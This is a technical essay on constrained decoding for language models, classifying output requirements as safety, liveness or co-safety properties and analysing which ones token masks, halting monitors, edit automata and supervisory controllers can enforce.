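# Safety and Liveness in Constrained Decoding: What Token Masking Can and Cannot Enforce

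## How constrained decoding works and what it promises

Constrained decoding is a technique for making a language model's output follow a fixed format, such as the syntax of a programming language or a record with named fields. At every step, the program that runs the model works out which continuations the format still permits and gives all others a probability of zero. Developers use the technique when another program has to read the output. For example, a parser that expects a list of numbers fails if the closing bracket is missing, and language models sometimes leave it out. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) notes that further training can make such errors rarer but does not guarantee conformance. Constrained decoding does guarantee it, but only under a certain condition.

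### From scores to text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are fragments that are often shorter than a word and sometimes run across punctuation. In an example from Guidance, the open-source project behind the llguidance engine, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits the string `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into twelve tokens. The word ULTIMATE takes three tokens, while the `":"` after `question` is a single token. A model's vocabulary, its full set of tokens, typically has between 32,000 and 256,000 entries.

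At each step the model takes the text so far, meaning the prompt and whatever it has already written, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Write $\ell_t(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that step, and $V$ for the vocabulary. Then

$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v))}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(\ell_t(w))}.$$

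This is the next-token distribution. The decoder, the program around the model, samples from it by drawing one token at random, then appends the token to the text and runs the model again.

Two things can stop this loop. The first is the end token, usually abbreviated EOS for "end of sequence", which adds no text and completes the output when the decoder draws it. It is an entry in the vocabulary like any other, so a decoder can permit or forbid it at a given step. The second is the operator's limit on the number of tokens in one run. A counter outside the model stops the loop at that limit, even in the middle of a word.

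### The mask

Constrained decoding adds a checker to the loop: a parser or an automaton that follows the text as it grows. Each step then runs like this:

1. From the checker's current state, the decoder computes the set of tokens that may come next. This set is the token mask.
2. It sets the logit of every token outside the mask to minus infinity.
3. It applies softmax, so that the remaining probabilities again sum to one.
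4. It samples a token.
5. If the token is the end token, the run is over. Otherwise the decoder appends the token and updates the checker's state.

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) presents essentially this loop as the outline that most constrained decoders share. The loop changes only the scores the model outputs, before a token is drawn, and leaves the model itself unchanged, so the same checker can serve many models.

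If $A_t$ is the mask at step $t$, the masked distribution is

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t(v))\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A_t]}{\sum_{w \in A_t} \exp(\ell_t(w))},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v \in A_t]$ is 1 for tokens in the mask and 0 for the rest. This is the form that Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, use. In effect the decoder divides the probability of each permitted token by the total probability of all permitted tokens, so a token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. The formula needs at least one token in $A_t$ to work with. A decoder that has none left has run into a dead end.

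*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a decoder that allows a token if at least one completion of the resulting text satisfies the constraint, and blocks it otherwise. A partial text that can still be completed into a permitted output is called a viable prefix, so the mask keeps exactly those tokens that lead from one viable prefix to another. Because the end token adds no text, checking only whether the text can still be completed would always allow it. The decoder therefore allows the end token only when the text is already a complete, permitted output.

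### Automata, grammars and one masked step

The set of permitted outputs is often infinite, and the checker needs a finite description of it. Computer scientists call such a set of strings a language. The simplest device for describing one is a finite automaton: a fixed number of states, with arrows between them that carry characters. A string belongs to the language if reading it leads from the start state to one of the accepting states. Regular expressions, the search patterns found in many text editors, describe the same class of languages. A context-free grammar is more powerful. It consists of rules that replace a symbol by a sequence of characters and further symbols, as in this grammar for lists of single digits:

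- list → `[` items `]`
- items → digit, or digit `,` items
- digit → `0`, `1`, … or `9`

The grammar generates `[7]` and `[1,2,3]`, but not `[1,,2]` or the unclosed `[1,2`. An automaton with four states is enough for a language this simple: nothing read yet, digit expected, digit just read, and list closed. If items can themselves be lists, as in `[1,[2,3]]`, nested to any depth, no fixed number of states is enough, because the checker has to track how many brackets are open. A pushdown automaton does this with a stack, adding a mark for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. Koo and colleagues point out that even deterministic pushdown automata, which have at most one possible move at each step, cover the syntax of most programming languages.

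Take the flat list again and suppose the output so far is `[1,2`. The automaton is in the state just past a digit, so a comma or a closing bracket may follow. With invented probabilities and a tiny vocabulary, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | In the mask? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.30 | yes | 0.50 |
| `]` | 0.20 | yes | 0.33 |
| `,3` | 0.10 | yes | 0.17 |
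| ` and` | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| `;` | 0.05 | no | 0 |
| end token | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.60, and dividing each token's probability by 0.60 gives the last column. The decoder masks the end token because `[1,2` is not yet a complete list. If the decoder now draws `]`, the automaton moves to its accepting state. Nothing may follow a closed list in this grammar, so the end token is the only token the mask permits, and its probability becomes 1, however low it was before masking.

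The token `,3` covers two symbols of the grammar at once, so an engine that compared tokens with grammar symbols one by one would wrongly block it. Park and colleagues call this mismatch between the model's tokens and the grammar's symbols the chief source of complexity in building such decoders. Mishandling it can also make the model's answers less accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, solve school mathematics problems and answer in JSON, a common text format for data. It got 41.5% right without constraints, 30.8% with a naive mask, and 41.8% with a mask that handled the overlapping tokens properly. We can't infer much about today's much stronger models from the exact figures, but the error was in the mask, and a better model would not correct it.

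### The guarantee and its condition

Alpay and Senturk prove that, in grammar-constrained sampling, every output terminated by the end token is in the language of the grammar. Their proof shows that each sampled token keeps the text a viable prefix and that the end token is available only when the text is already in the language.

This conclusion depends only on the second part, the rule that withholds the end token until the text parses. The proposition would also hold for a decoder that applied only this rule and allowed every ordinary token. Most of its runs would soon reach text that no continuation can repair and would never finish, but the few that did finish would be correct. Looking ahead at every step is needed only to keep a valid ending possible.

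The proposition also does not cover masked runs that do not end. In the list example, the decoder can keep alternating commas and digits. Each step is legal and leaves the beginning of a valid list, but the list is incomplete until the decoder draws the closing bracket. If the token limit cuts the run off at `[1,2,2,`, the caller receives a string outside the language. Similarly, the model loop in Guidance's pseudo-code runs until it has produced the maximum number of tokens, and its checker accepts the fragment `{"a":1,"` because it contains no errors so far. Guidance calls the resulting sequence valid according to the parser's rules, but "valid" here can only mean free of syntax errors up to that point.

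In program verification, this gap is the difference between partial and total correctness. A program is partially correct if its answer is right whenever it halts, and totally correct if it also always halts. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and return the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would be partially correct, since any number it returned would fit that description. Nobody knows whether it would be totally correct, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. A program that loops forever on every input is also partially correct, for any specification, because it never gives a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, a decoder whose mask never allowed the end token would satisfy the proposition for every grammar.

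Constrained decoding guarantees partial correctness, meaning that if the run ends with the end token, the output is in the language. Total correctness would also require that the run does end this way, which the mask described so far does not guarantee.

The proposition also doesn't specify how often each permitted text appears. Alpay and Senturk define a language with two members, `a` and `ba`. Their model begins with `a` in 60% of cases and with `b` in 40%, but after `b` it nearly always writes a second `b`, which the language doesn't allow. Without a mask, the model produces exactly `a` in 6% of runs and `ba` in 0.4%, so `ba` makes up about one in sixteen of its valid outputs. With the mask, `ba` makes up 40%, because `b` is a legal first token and the mask then forces the `a`. Both outputs are in the language, as promised, but they appear at different rates than if the model generated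 freely and only the valid results were kept. A user who assumes the two methods are equivalent will misjudge how likely the model was to write each output without the mask.

### Who uses it

Constrained decoding is now in common use. According to Guidance, it became popular through the library of the same name, which Microsoft released in 2023, and through Structured Outputs, a feature OpenAI added to its API in August 2024. The developer supplies a JSON schema, a description of the fields and types a record must have, and the model's output has to follow it. By May 2025 OpenAI had moved this feature to the llguidance engine, which also runs inside widely used open-source serving software such as llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. Constrained decoding is practical largely because it is fast. The engine can compute the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, and Guidance reports an average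 of about 50 microseconds per mask on its own benchmark, compared with the 0.1 to 10 milliseconds available per step.

XGrammar is the other engine that comes up most often. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for agents, which are models that call external tools such as a weather service. The model writes free text until it produces a tag that names a tool. The grammar for that tool's arguments then constrains the output until the arguments are complete, and the free text resumes. The grammar therefore constrains only parts of the output. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* documentation includes ready-made formats for Llama, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and many other model families.

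Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5, attributes schema compliance to constrained decoding with a compiled grammar. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the same technique grammar-constrained sampling when it is applied to tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, whose examples run on GPT-6 Astra, says developers can also attach their own grammar to a tool, and llguidance constrains the sampling. The providers support different languages. Anthropic excludes recursive schemas, which rules out lists nested to any depth, while OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide includes a recursive example, a page element whose children are further page elements. Google's *Structured outputs* documentation offers schema-following responses for Gemini, but that promise alone does not establish that Google uses a mask.

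OpenAI writes that the model will "always" adhere to the schema, but both OpenAI and Anthropic list exceptions, including safety refusals and runs that hit the token limit. Anthropic also says that when a schema lists the allowed values, the output may capitalise them differently, with no error or special stop signal. A mask that enforced the exact strings would prevent this, so a product can allow slightly more outputs than the developer's schema does.

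OpenAI also warns that under a custom grammar a model can produce very long or repetitive output that is syntactically valid but wrong in meaning. Developers usually want more than valid syntax. A developer using a model to process invoices may require that the total be a number, that no customer's phone number appear, that the record eventually mention every item on the invoice, and that the total be correct. Which of these requirements does a guarantee of the form "if the run ends, the output is in the language" cover?

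## Safety and liveness, defined for generated text

The invoice requirements differ in when a violation becomes certain. If the model writes a customer's phone number, the output is wrong as soon as the last digit appears, and no later text can fix it. If the record has not yet mentioned the third item on the invoice, nothing is wrong yet, because the model may still mention it. Since the 1970s, researchers in program verification have called the first kind of requirement safety and the second liveness. Their definitions apply to generated text with one adjustment, which changes how some familiar requirements are classified.

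"Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm. For example, a rule that no output may contain the letter q is a safety property.

### From Lamport to Alpern and Schneider

In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving that a program is partially correct and that it terminates. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he began writing algorithms for several cooperating processes in 1973 and found it very easy to make mistakes. He wanted to prove his algorithms correct, but Floyd's two properties did not fit because most such algorithms are designed to run indefinitely.

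Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, therefore generalised partial correctness and termination to safety and liveness. Safety means that something will not happen, and liveness means that something must happen. Partial correctness is a safety property because it rules out stopping with the wrong output. Termination is a liveness property. In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that no message ever goes into a full buffer or comes out of an empty one. Lamport could prove this while allowing executions in which the computer runs the same process at every step. Proofs of liveness have to exclude such executions because the other process would never run.

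These descriptions were informal. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the one for liveness. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of program states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. Write $S$ for the set of states, $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ for the infinite ones, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

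$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0\;\; \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

and a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\;\; \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

If $P$ is a safety property, every execution outside $P$ has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend to an execution in $P$. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call this a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property.

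In his 1984 definition of safety, Lamport assumed that repeating a state makes no difference to a property. Alpern and Schneider dropped this assumption, which suits text better because a rule against writing the same word twice in a row can then count as a safety property.

They thought their definition of liveness was as permissive as it could be. If a proposed liveness property had some finite beginning with no good continuation, reaching that beginning would be an irreparable bad event, so the property would be partly about safety. They did not claim to have proved the definition right, since "good thing" has no exact meaning to check it against.

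### Runs that end

Outputs are finite, but the theory is about infinite sequences. Alpern and Schneider make a terminating execution infinite by repeating its final state forever, and we can do the same for text by repeating the end token, $e$. The list `[7]` becomes the sequence `[`, `7`, `]`, $e$, $e$, $e$, and so on. No decoder generates the extra end tokens. We add them so that ended runs and endless runs belong to a single set $R$, which contains every infinite sequence of tokens in which nothing but $e$ follows an $e$. An output cut off by the token limit is a finite prefix that many runs share, not a member of $R$.

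Beginnings and continuations must now come from $R$. After the end token, a text can continue only with more end tokens. Alpern and Schneider's executions have no such restriction, because a program that has stayed in one state for a thousand steps may still leave it.

It follows that liveness is a narrow class for generated text. Suppose $P$ is a liveness property over $R$, and take the beginning "hello" followed by $e$. Some continuation of this beginning must satisfy $P$, and its only continuation is the ended run "hello", so that run is in $P$. The same argument works for every other ended run. Conversely, any property that contains all ended runs is a liveness property, because every partial text can be continued by ending it. The liveness properties of generated text are therefore exactly those that contain every ended run. The strongest of them is "the run ends", and a liveness property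 can exclude only runs that go on for ever.

By this standard, "the text mentions the word *refund*" is not a liveness property, even though it requires something to happen, because a run that has ended without the word can no longer satisfy it. It is a co-safety property, which Kupferman and Vardi define as a property whose complement is a safety property. Equivalently, every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, a finite beginning whose continuations all satisfy it. Any beginning that contains *refund* is a good prefix, because later tokens cannot remove the word.

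Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, point out that co-safety, which they call guarantee, could serve as an alternative formal version of Lamport's informal liveness. A developer who writes that a record "must eventually mention" an item probably means something like this. In runtime verification, a monitor watches an execution and gives a verdict on what it has seen. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, allows three verdicts: true, false and undecided. For *refund*, the verdict stays undecided until the word appears or the run ends, so it may stay undecided forever.

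The end token also helps the monitor by showing when an output is complete. Some researchers work with properties that include both finite and infinite sequences, without an end marker, so an observer who sees `[7]` can't tell whether more will follow. Amjad and colleagues report that in this setting, the only properties a finite observation can always settle are the one that every sequence satisfies and the one that none does. With an end token, `[7]` and `[7]` followed by $e$ are different prefixes, and a monitor that sees the second can settle many more properties.

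### Closed sets, dense sets and the decomposition theorem

Alpern and Schneider also give the two definitions a topological form, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin. The runs that share a given finite prefix form a basic open set, and any union of these sets is open. A set is closed if the runs outside it form an open set, and dense if every nonempty open set contains a member of it. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

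A set of sequences is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different sequences as $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of entries they share before they first differ. Under this distance, the lists `[1]`, `[1,1]`, `[1,1,1]` and so on converge to the endless run `[1,1,1,…`, because they agree with it on longer and longer beginnings. Each list is valid and ends, but their limit never closes its bracket. The property "the run ends with a valid list" is therefore not closed, so it is not a safety property.

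It isn't a liveness property either, because `[1,,` is beyond repair. Most properties fall into neither class, and the only one that belongs to both is the set of all runs, which excludes nothing. But Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The argument is short enough to give in full. Let $\overline{P}$ be the set of all runs that have no bad prefix for $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let

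$$M = P \cup (R \setminus \overline{P}),$$

so that $M$ contains the runs in $P$ and the runs outside $\overline{P}$. A run that belongs to both $\overline{P}$ and $M$ must be in $P$, so $P = \overline{P} \cap M$. It remains to show that $M$ is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If some continuation of it is in $P$, that continuation is in $M$. If none is, the beginning is a bad prefix, all its continuations lie outside $\overline{P}$, and so they are all in $M$.

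Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem in a different way and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step.

### The same word for finite strings

Papers on constrained decoding mostly work with finite strings rather than infinite runs. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraints on meaning, defines a constraint as a predicate on finite strings and calls viable prefixes "completable". *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) calls the set of viable prefixes the "prefix language".

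When only finite strings count, "safety" means that the set of permitted strings is prefix-closed, so every prefix of a permitted string is also permitted. This condition comes from the same idea that a violation cannot be repaired. If a string is not permitted, none of its extensions can be permitted either, which is the contrapositive of prefix closure.

The set of valid JSON objects is not prefix-closed. For example, `{"a":1}` is a JSON object, but its prefix `{"a":1` is not. In fact, no proper prefix of a JSON object is a JSON object, because the object is complete only when its first brace closes. The set of viable prefixes of JSON objects is prefix-closed, but it includes incomplete objects, and a developer who asks for JSON wants a complete one.

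The classification changes when the property is about runs. "If the run ends, its text is a JSON object" is a safety property, because an incomplete object followed by the end token is a bad prefix. The same is true of "if the run ends, its text is in $L$" for any set $L$ of texts, since every violation can be detected by the end token at the latest. All four invoice requirements fit this form, including the requirement that the total be correct. A guarantee of partial correctness could in principle cover all four, but it would not guarantee that the record ever ends.

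The classification depends only on where in a run a violation shows, not on whether any program can recognise the texts in $L$. For example, let $L$ be the set of programs that halt on every input. "If the run ends, its text is in $L$" is still a safety property of the run, although no algorithm can decide membership in $L$ for all programs. Halting is a liveness property of the generated program's executions, which are separate from the runs that generated its text.

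The two levels are easy to confuse in the literature. *AGDecode* (2026) describes constrained decoding for "safety properties" of C programs, meaning the absence of selected kinds of undefined behaviour. An operation has undefined behaviour if the C standard fixes no result for it, as with reading past the end of an array. Those properties concern what the program does when it runs. From here on, safety and liveness refer to the run that produces the text.

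### Valid JSON, taken apart

A developer usually wants more than the conditional. The run should end, and its text should be in $L$. Call this property $P_L$. Applying the decomposition theorem to it gives two parts:

- **Safety part.** Every prefix of the text is viable, and the end token comes only after a member of $L$.
- **Liveness part.** A run whose text stays viable eventually ends.

With $L$ as the set of JSON objects, four runs show how the parts divide the work:

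| Run | Safety part | Liveness part |
|---|---|---|
| `{"a":1}`, then the end token | holds | holds |
| `{"a":1`, then the end token | fails at the end token | holds |
| `{"a":1]`, then anything at all | fails at `]` | holds |
| `{"a":1111…`, with digits for ever | holds | fails, but at no particular step |

The liveness part holds for `{"a":1]` because it only concerns runs that stay viable, and this run stopped being viable at the `]`. In the bottom row, no single step makes the run go wrong, because each digit is legal and a closing brace would still complete the object after any number of digits.

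$P_L$ can be split into safety and liveness parts in more than one way. Alpern and Schneider describe total correctness as partial correctness combined with termination. In decoding terms, the safety part would then be "if the run ends, the text is in $L$" and the liveness part "the run ends". The intersection is still $P_L$, but the two splits differ in how early the safety part rejects a mistake. After `{"a":1]`, partial correctness alone allows the run to continue forever but not to end, which is how the decoder that only withholds the end token behaves. The safety part in the list above is the smallest possible, so it rejects the text at the bracket.

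The two parts also need different proofs. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. *ChopChop* describes constrained decoding this way, with "the text so far is completable" as the invariant. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, which usually means finding a quantity that falls as the run proceeds and cannot fall forever. An ordinary grammar mask provides no such quantity. In the digit list, for example, the distance to a complete output is one token after `[1`, two after `[1,`, and one again after `[1,1`.

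### When ending correctly is a safety property

For some languages the liveness part is unnecessary. If the only permitted outputs are `yes` and `no`, for example, a masked run cannot continue forever. It follows from the definitions that, over a finite vocabulary, $P_L$ is a safety property exactly when $L$, taken as a set of token sequences, is finite. A finite set of texts corresponds to a finite set of token sequences because every ordinary token adds at least one character or byte.

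Suppose first that $L$ is finite and that its longest member has $n$ tokens. A run violates $P_L$ if it ends on a text outside $L$ or never ends. In the first case, the text plus the end token is a bad prefix. In the second, the first $n+1$ tokens are a bad prefix, because no member of $L$ is that long. Every violation therefore has a bad prefix, so $P_L$ is a safety property.

Now suppose that $L$ is infinite. Arrange all prefixes of members of $L$ in a tree, with the empty text as the root and each other prefix a child of the prefix one token shorter. The tree is infinite, and each node has finitely many children, at most one per vocabulary token, so the tree contains an infinite branch by König's lemma. To construct one, start at the root, which has infinitely many members of $L$ below it. Because the root has finitely many children, at least one child also has infinitely many members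 below it. Move to that child and repeat. The resulting branch is an infinite run, so it violates $P_L$. Yet each of its prefixes is viable, so none of them is bad. Hence $P_L$ is not a safety property.

The finite vocabulary matters because, with infinitely many tokens, $L$ could be the set of all one-token texts. That set is infinite, but every violation would appear within two steps.

How the rule applies depends on small details of the format. JSON allows any amount of white space between its symbols, so even a record whose only field is true or false makes $L$ infinite unless the grammar fixes the spacing. A single free-text field or a number with no limit on its digits also makes $L$ infinite. In all these cases, the proof shows that an endless run exists in which every step is legal. The classification does not show how likely such a run is, because that depends on the model.

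Let $L_{\le N}$ be the set of members of $L$ that have at most $N$ tokens. This set is finite for any $L$ because there are only finitely many token sequences of that length, so "the run ends within $N$ tokens and its text is in $L$" is a safety property. The length bound turns the liveness requirement into a deadline, and a missed deadline can be detected at a definite step. The number of tokens left also provides a falling quantity, since it drops by one at each step.

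Verification researchers have seen the same effect in systems with clocks. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a promise to respond eventually is a classic liveness property, while a promise to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. He attributes this to time advancing by itself. In a decoder, the token count serves as the clock because it advances with every token drawn.

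The bound changes which prefixes are bad. Suppose each character is a token and $N$ is 5. After `[1,2` the digit-list grammar allows a comma or a closing bracket, but a comma would be the fifth token and leave no room to close the list, so `[1,2,` is now a bad prefix. A counter that only stops the loop after five tokens could return that string. To meet the bounded requirement, a decoder must account for the remaining length when it computes its mask, and it cannot produce any correct output longer than $N$.

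### Eight requirements classified

The table applies the definitions to requirements of the kind that developers write down. Each verdict is for the wording in the left column.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text never contains a banned string | Safety | The prefix that completes the string is bad. |
| If the run ends, its brackets are balanced | Safety | Unbalanced text plus the end token is a bad prefix. |
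| The text mentions a given word | Co-safety, but neither safety nor liveness | The prefix that completes the word is good. A run can end without the word, or go on for ever without it. |
| The run ends | Liveness and co-safety | Any partial text can still end, and a prefix with the end token is good. |
| The run ends within $N$ tokens | Safety and co-safety | The outcome is certain after $N+1$ steps. |
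| Every opened tag is closed | None of the three | Ending with an open tag is a bad prefix, but leaving a tag open for ever is not visible on any prefix. |
| The text cites only listed sources | Safety, once "cites" has a fixed form | The first complete citation outside the list is a bad prefix. |
| The output answers the question | Open | The wording does not determine a set of runs. |

Small changes of wording can move a requirement to another row of the table. "The brackets are balanced at the end" is a safety property if it applies only to text that ends, as in the table. If it also requires the text to end, it becomes $P_L$ for an infinite $L$ and has a liveness part as well.

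The tag requirement resembles a standard example from verification, that every request is eventually acknowledged. Amjad and colleagues note that in a system that never stops, no finite observation can show whether this property holds, because an acknowledgement may still come and a new request may still follow. A run of text can stop, and we can then tell whether the requirement was met. A developer who only cares about finished documents can therefore rewrite the requirement as "the run does not end while a tag is open", which is a safety property.

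A requirement to mention a word also needs a decision, though a smaller one, about what counts as a mention. If *tax* has to stand alone as a word, the text `tax` is not yet a good prefix, because the next token may turn it into *taxation*. It becomes a good prefix once the next token is a space, a full stop or the end token. If synonyms also count, someone has to list them.

The citation rule depends more on its definition. If every citation must appear between two markers and the list of sources is fixed before generation starts, a checker can compare each completed citation with the list. If a remark such as "a well-known Dutch trial found" also counts as a citation, there may be no agreed point in the text at which the violation happens, and therefore no bad prefix.

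"Answers the question" cannot be classified until someone decides which texts count as answers to a given prompt, including whether a relevant but false answer counts. Once that set, $A$, is fixed, the earlier results apply. "If the run ends, its text is in $A$" is a safety property, but "the run ends and its text is in $A$" is a safety property only if $A$ is finite, as it would be for a multiple-choice question. A requirement that the model give the same answer every time it gets the question would still fall outside the scheme, because it compares several runs, and a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is true or false of a single run.

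## Which properties a token mask can enforce

Classifying a requirement shows when a violation becomes certain, but not whether a decoder can prevent it. Security researchers have studied which rules a mechanism can impose on an untrusted program by watching it run and intervening. A runtime monitor of the kind Bollig describes only gives verdicts, while an enforcement mechanism also changes what the program does next. The rules such a mechanism can enforce depend on the changes it can make.

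### Monitors that can only halt

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms such as firewalls and security kernels, which watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism knows the steps so far, but not the program's future steps or the other executions it might have had. Schneider derives three conditions from this:

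- The rule judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
- If the rule rejects a partial execution, it also rejects every extension of it. The program might stop at exactly that point, and the mechanism would then have let a violation through.
- If the rule rejects an execution, it already rejects some finite beginning of it.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller provide the service, because a seller who stops acting never takes a forbidden step.

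Halting a program does not enforce every safety property. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program does not enforce it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting does work, since a halted program takes no more steps.

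*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) identifies another obstacle, which is that a monitor's intervention can itself violate the policy. For example, if a program must perform a certain action before it terminates, a monitor that halts the program before it has done so breaks the rule. The paper therefore requires a mechanism's interventions to comply with the policy.

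Stopping early often violates a rule about text, so a token mask can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to ending the run cannot. Suppose the rule is "if the run ends, its text is a JSON object", and the model has written `{"a":1` and is about to add `]`. The monitor can end the run before `]` is added, but this leaves an incomplete object. A mask removes `]` from the options, so the decoder draws another token. A mask can also enforce "the run does not end before the word *refund* appears" by withholding the end token until then, whereas the monitor cannot keep a run going.

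Hamlen and colleagues also make explicit a condition that Schneider had left implicit, which they credit to earlier work by Viswanathan. For every finite execution, the mechanism must be able to compute whether the execution is acceptable. Their monitors can read the text of the program they watch, so "the program eventually halts" satisfies Schneider's three conditions, since a monitor that knew whether the program halts could reject a looping program at its first step. The computability condition rules this policy out, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. The checker behind a token mask reads the tokens and not the model that produces them, so it could not make such a prediction anyway. But it does have to compute a mask at every step, and the theorem for masks includes the same condition.

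### Monitors that can edit

Real monitors can often do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), model the stronger ones as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. They judge a monitor by whether it is sound, meaning that the actions outsiders can observe always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of executions that already obeyed the policy. Both standards are needed because a monitor that does nothing is transparent, and one that blocks everything is often sound.

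Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties largely because they can buffer actions. An edit automaton can suppress an action, remember it, and insert it later, once the suppressed actions form an acceptable sequence. This works for an infinite execution if the buffered actions keep reaching that point, because the automaton can release them each time.

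An application can do the same with a model's output by showing the user nothing until the end token arrives. The text `{"a":1` still passes through the decoder, but the user sees either nothing or a complete object. Ligatti and colleagues work with finite and infinite sequences that have no end marker. In that setting, "the visible text is empty or a complete object" is not a safety property, because an opening brace on the screen would violate it and later text could repair the violation. An application that withholds output this way cannot stream text (display it as the model writes it), and the user sees nothing if the model never finishes.

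A token mask can't buffer tokens, because each token becomes part of the text as soon as the decoder draws it, and the mask can't remove it afterward. The mask can imitate insertion, though, by allowing only one token, which the decoder must then draw.

Transparency also needs a new meaning for masks. A monitor receives proposed actions one at a time and can leave a compliant sequence unchanged, whereas a masked model produces a probability distribution over next tokens, so there is no proposed sequence to preserve. The natural counterpart is to keep every compliant run possible. A sound mask that does this enforces the property exactly, meaning it permits all compliant runs and no others. The probabilities of those runs may still change, as they did for `ba` in Alpay and Senturk's example.

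### The mask as a supervisor

Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that Ramadge and Wonham introduced in 1987, is a closer match to constrained decoding. It applies to systems that move from event to event, such as a production line. A supervisor watches the events and, after each one, disables some of those that could come next. The system, called the plant, determines which of the remaining events occurs. In constrained decoding, the language model is the plant, the tokens are the events, and the mask disables some of them.

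The theory distinguishes controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, from uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. A machine's start command is usually controllable and its breakdown is not. Let $K$ be the set of event sequences the designer wants, $\overline{K}$ the set of all their prefixes, $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events, and $L(G)$ the set of sequences the plant can produce. A supervisor that permits exactly the prefixes in $\overline{K}$ exists, for nonempty $K \subseteq L(G)$, if and only if

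$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, an uncontrollable event must never lead from a permitted beginning to a forbidden one.

Every token is controllable, including the end token, because the decoder can give any of them probability zero. If tokens are the only events, $\Sigma_u$ is empty and the condition always holds. But a run can also stop for reasons outside the vocabulary, such as when a user closes the window or a server times out. We can model these as an uncontrollable event that ends the run and returns the text so far. If this event can happen at any point and the returned text must belong to a language $L$, then every partial text the mask permits must be in $L$. The permitted texts therefore form a prefix-closed set, which is Schneider's second condition. No mask can meet this requirement for JSON objects, because a cut before the first token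 returns the empty text, which is not a JSON object. A cut-off at a known token count is easier to handle because the mask can take the limit into account, whereas a timeout in seconds resembles Schneider's clock.

Uncontrollable events can also force a mechanism to decide early. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot stop the program from using it, but can suppress the program's announcement that it has finished. To be safe, the service has to suppress the announcement whenever the program might use the resource afterwards, and no algorithm can decide this for all programs. If the service could block each use, it could wait and block the first one after the announcement. A mask can block each token, so if the model has written that there are three findings, the mask can wait until the model starts a fourth and block it there, provided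 a checker can recognise where a finding starts.

In supervisory control, a supervisor is non-blocking if every sequence it permits can be extended to a complete task. For a decoder, a complete task is a text in $L$ followed by the end token, so the mask that keeps exactly the viable prefixes is a non-blocking supervisor.

Two non-blocking masks may block when a decoder combines them. Halting monitors don't have this problem because, as Schneider notes, monitors that run side by side enforce the conjunction of their policies. Suppose one rule allows only the texts `ax` and `b`, another allows only `ay` and `b`, and each letter is a token. Both masks allow `a` as the first token. If the decoder draws it, the first mask then allows only `x` and the second only `y`, so no token satisfies both, and the decoder can no longer produce `b`, the only text that satisfies both rules. The decoder should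 instead compute one mask from the combined rule, which would exclude `a` at the start.

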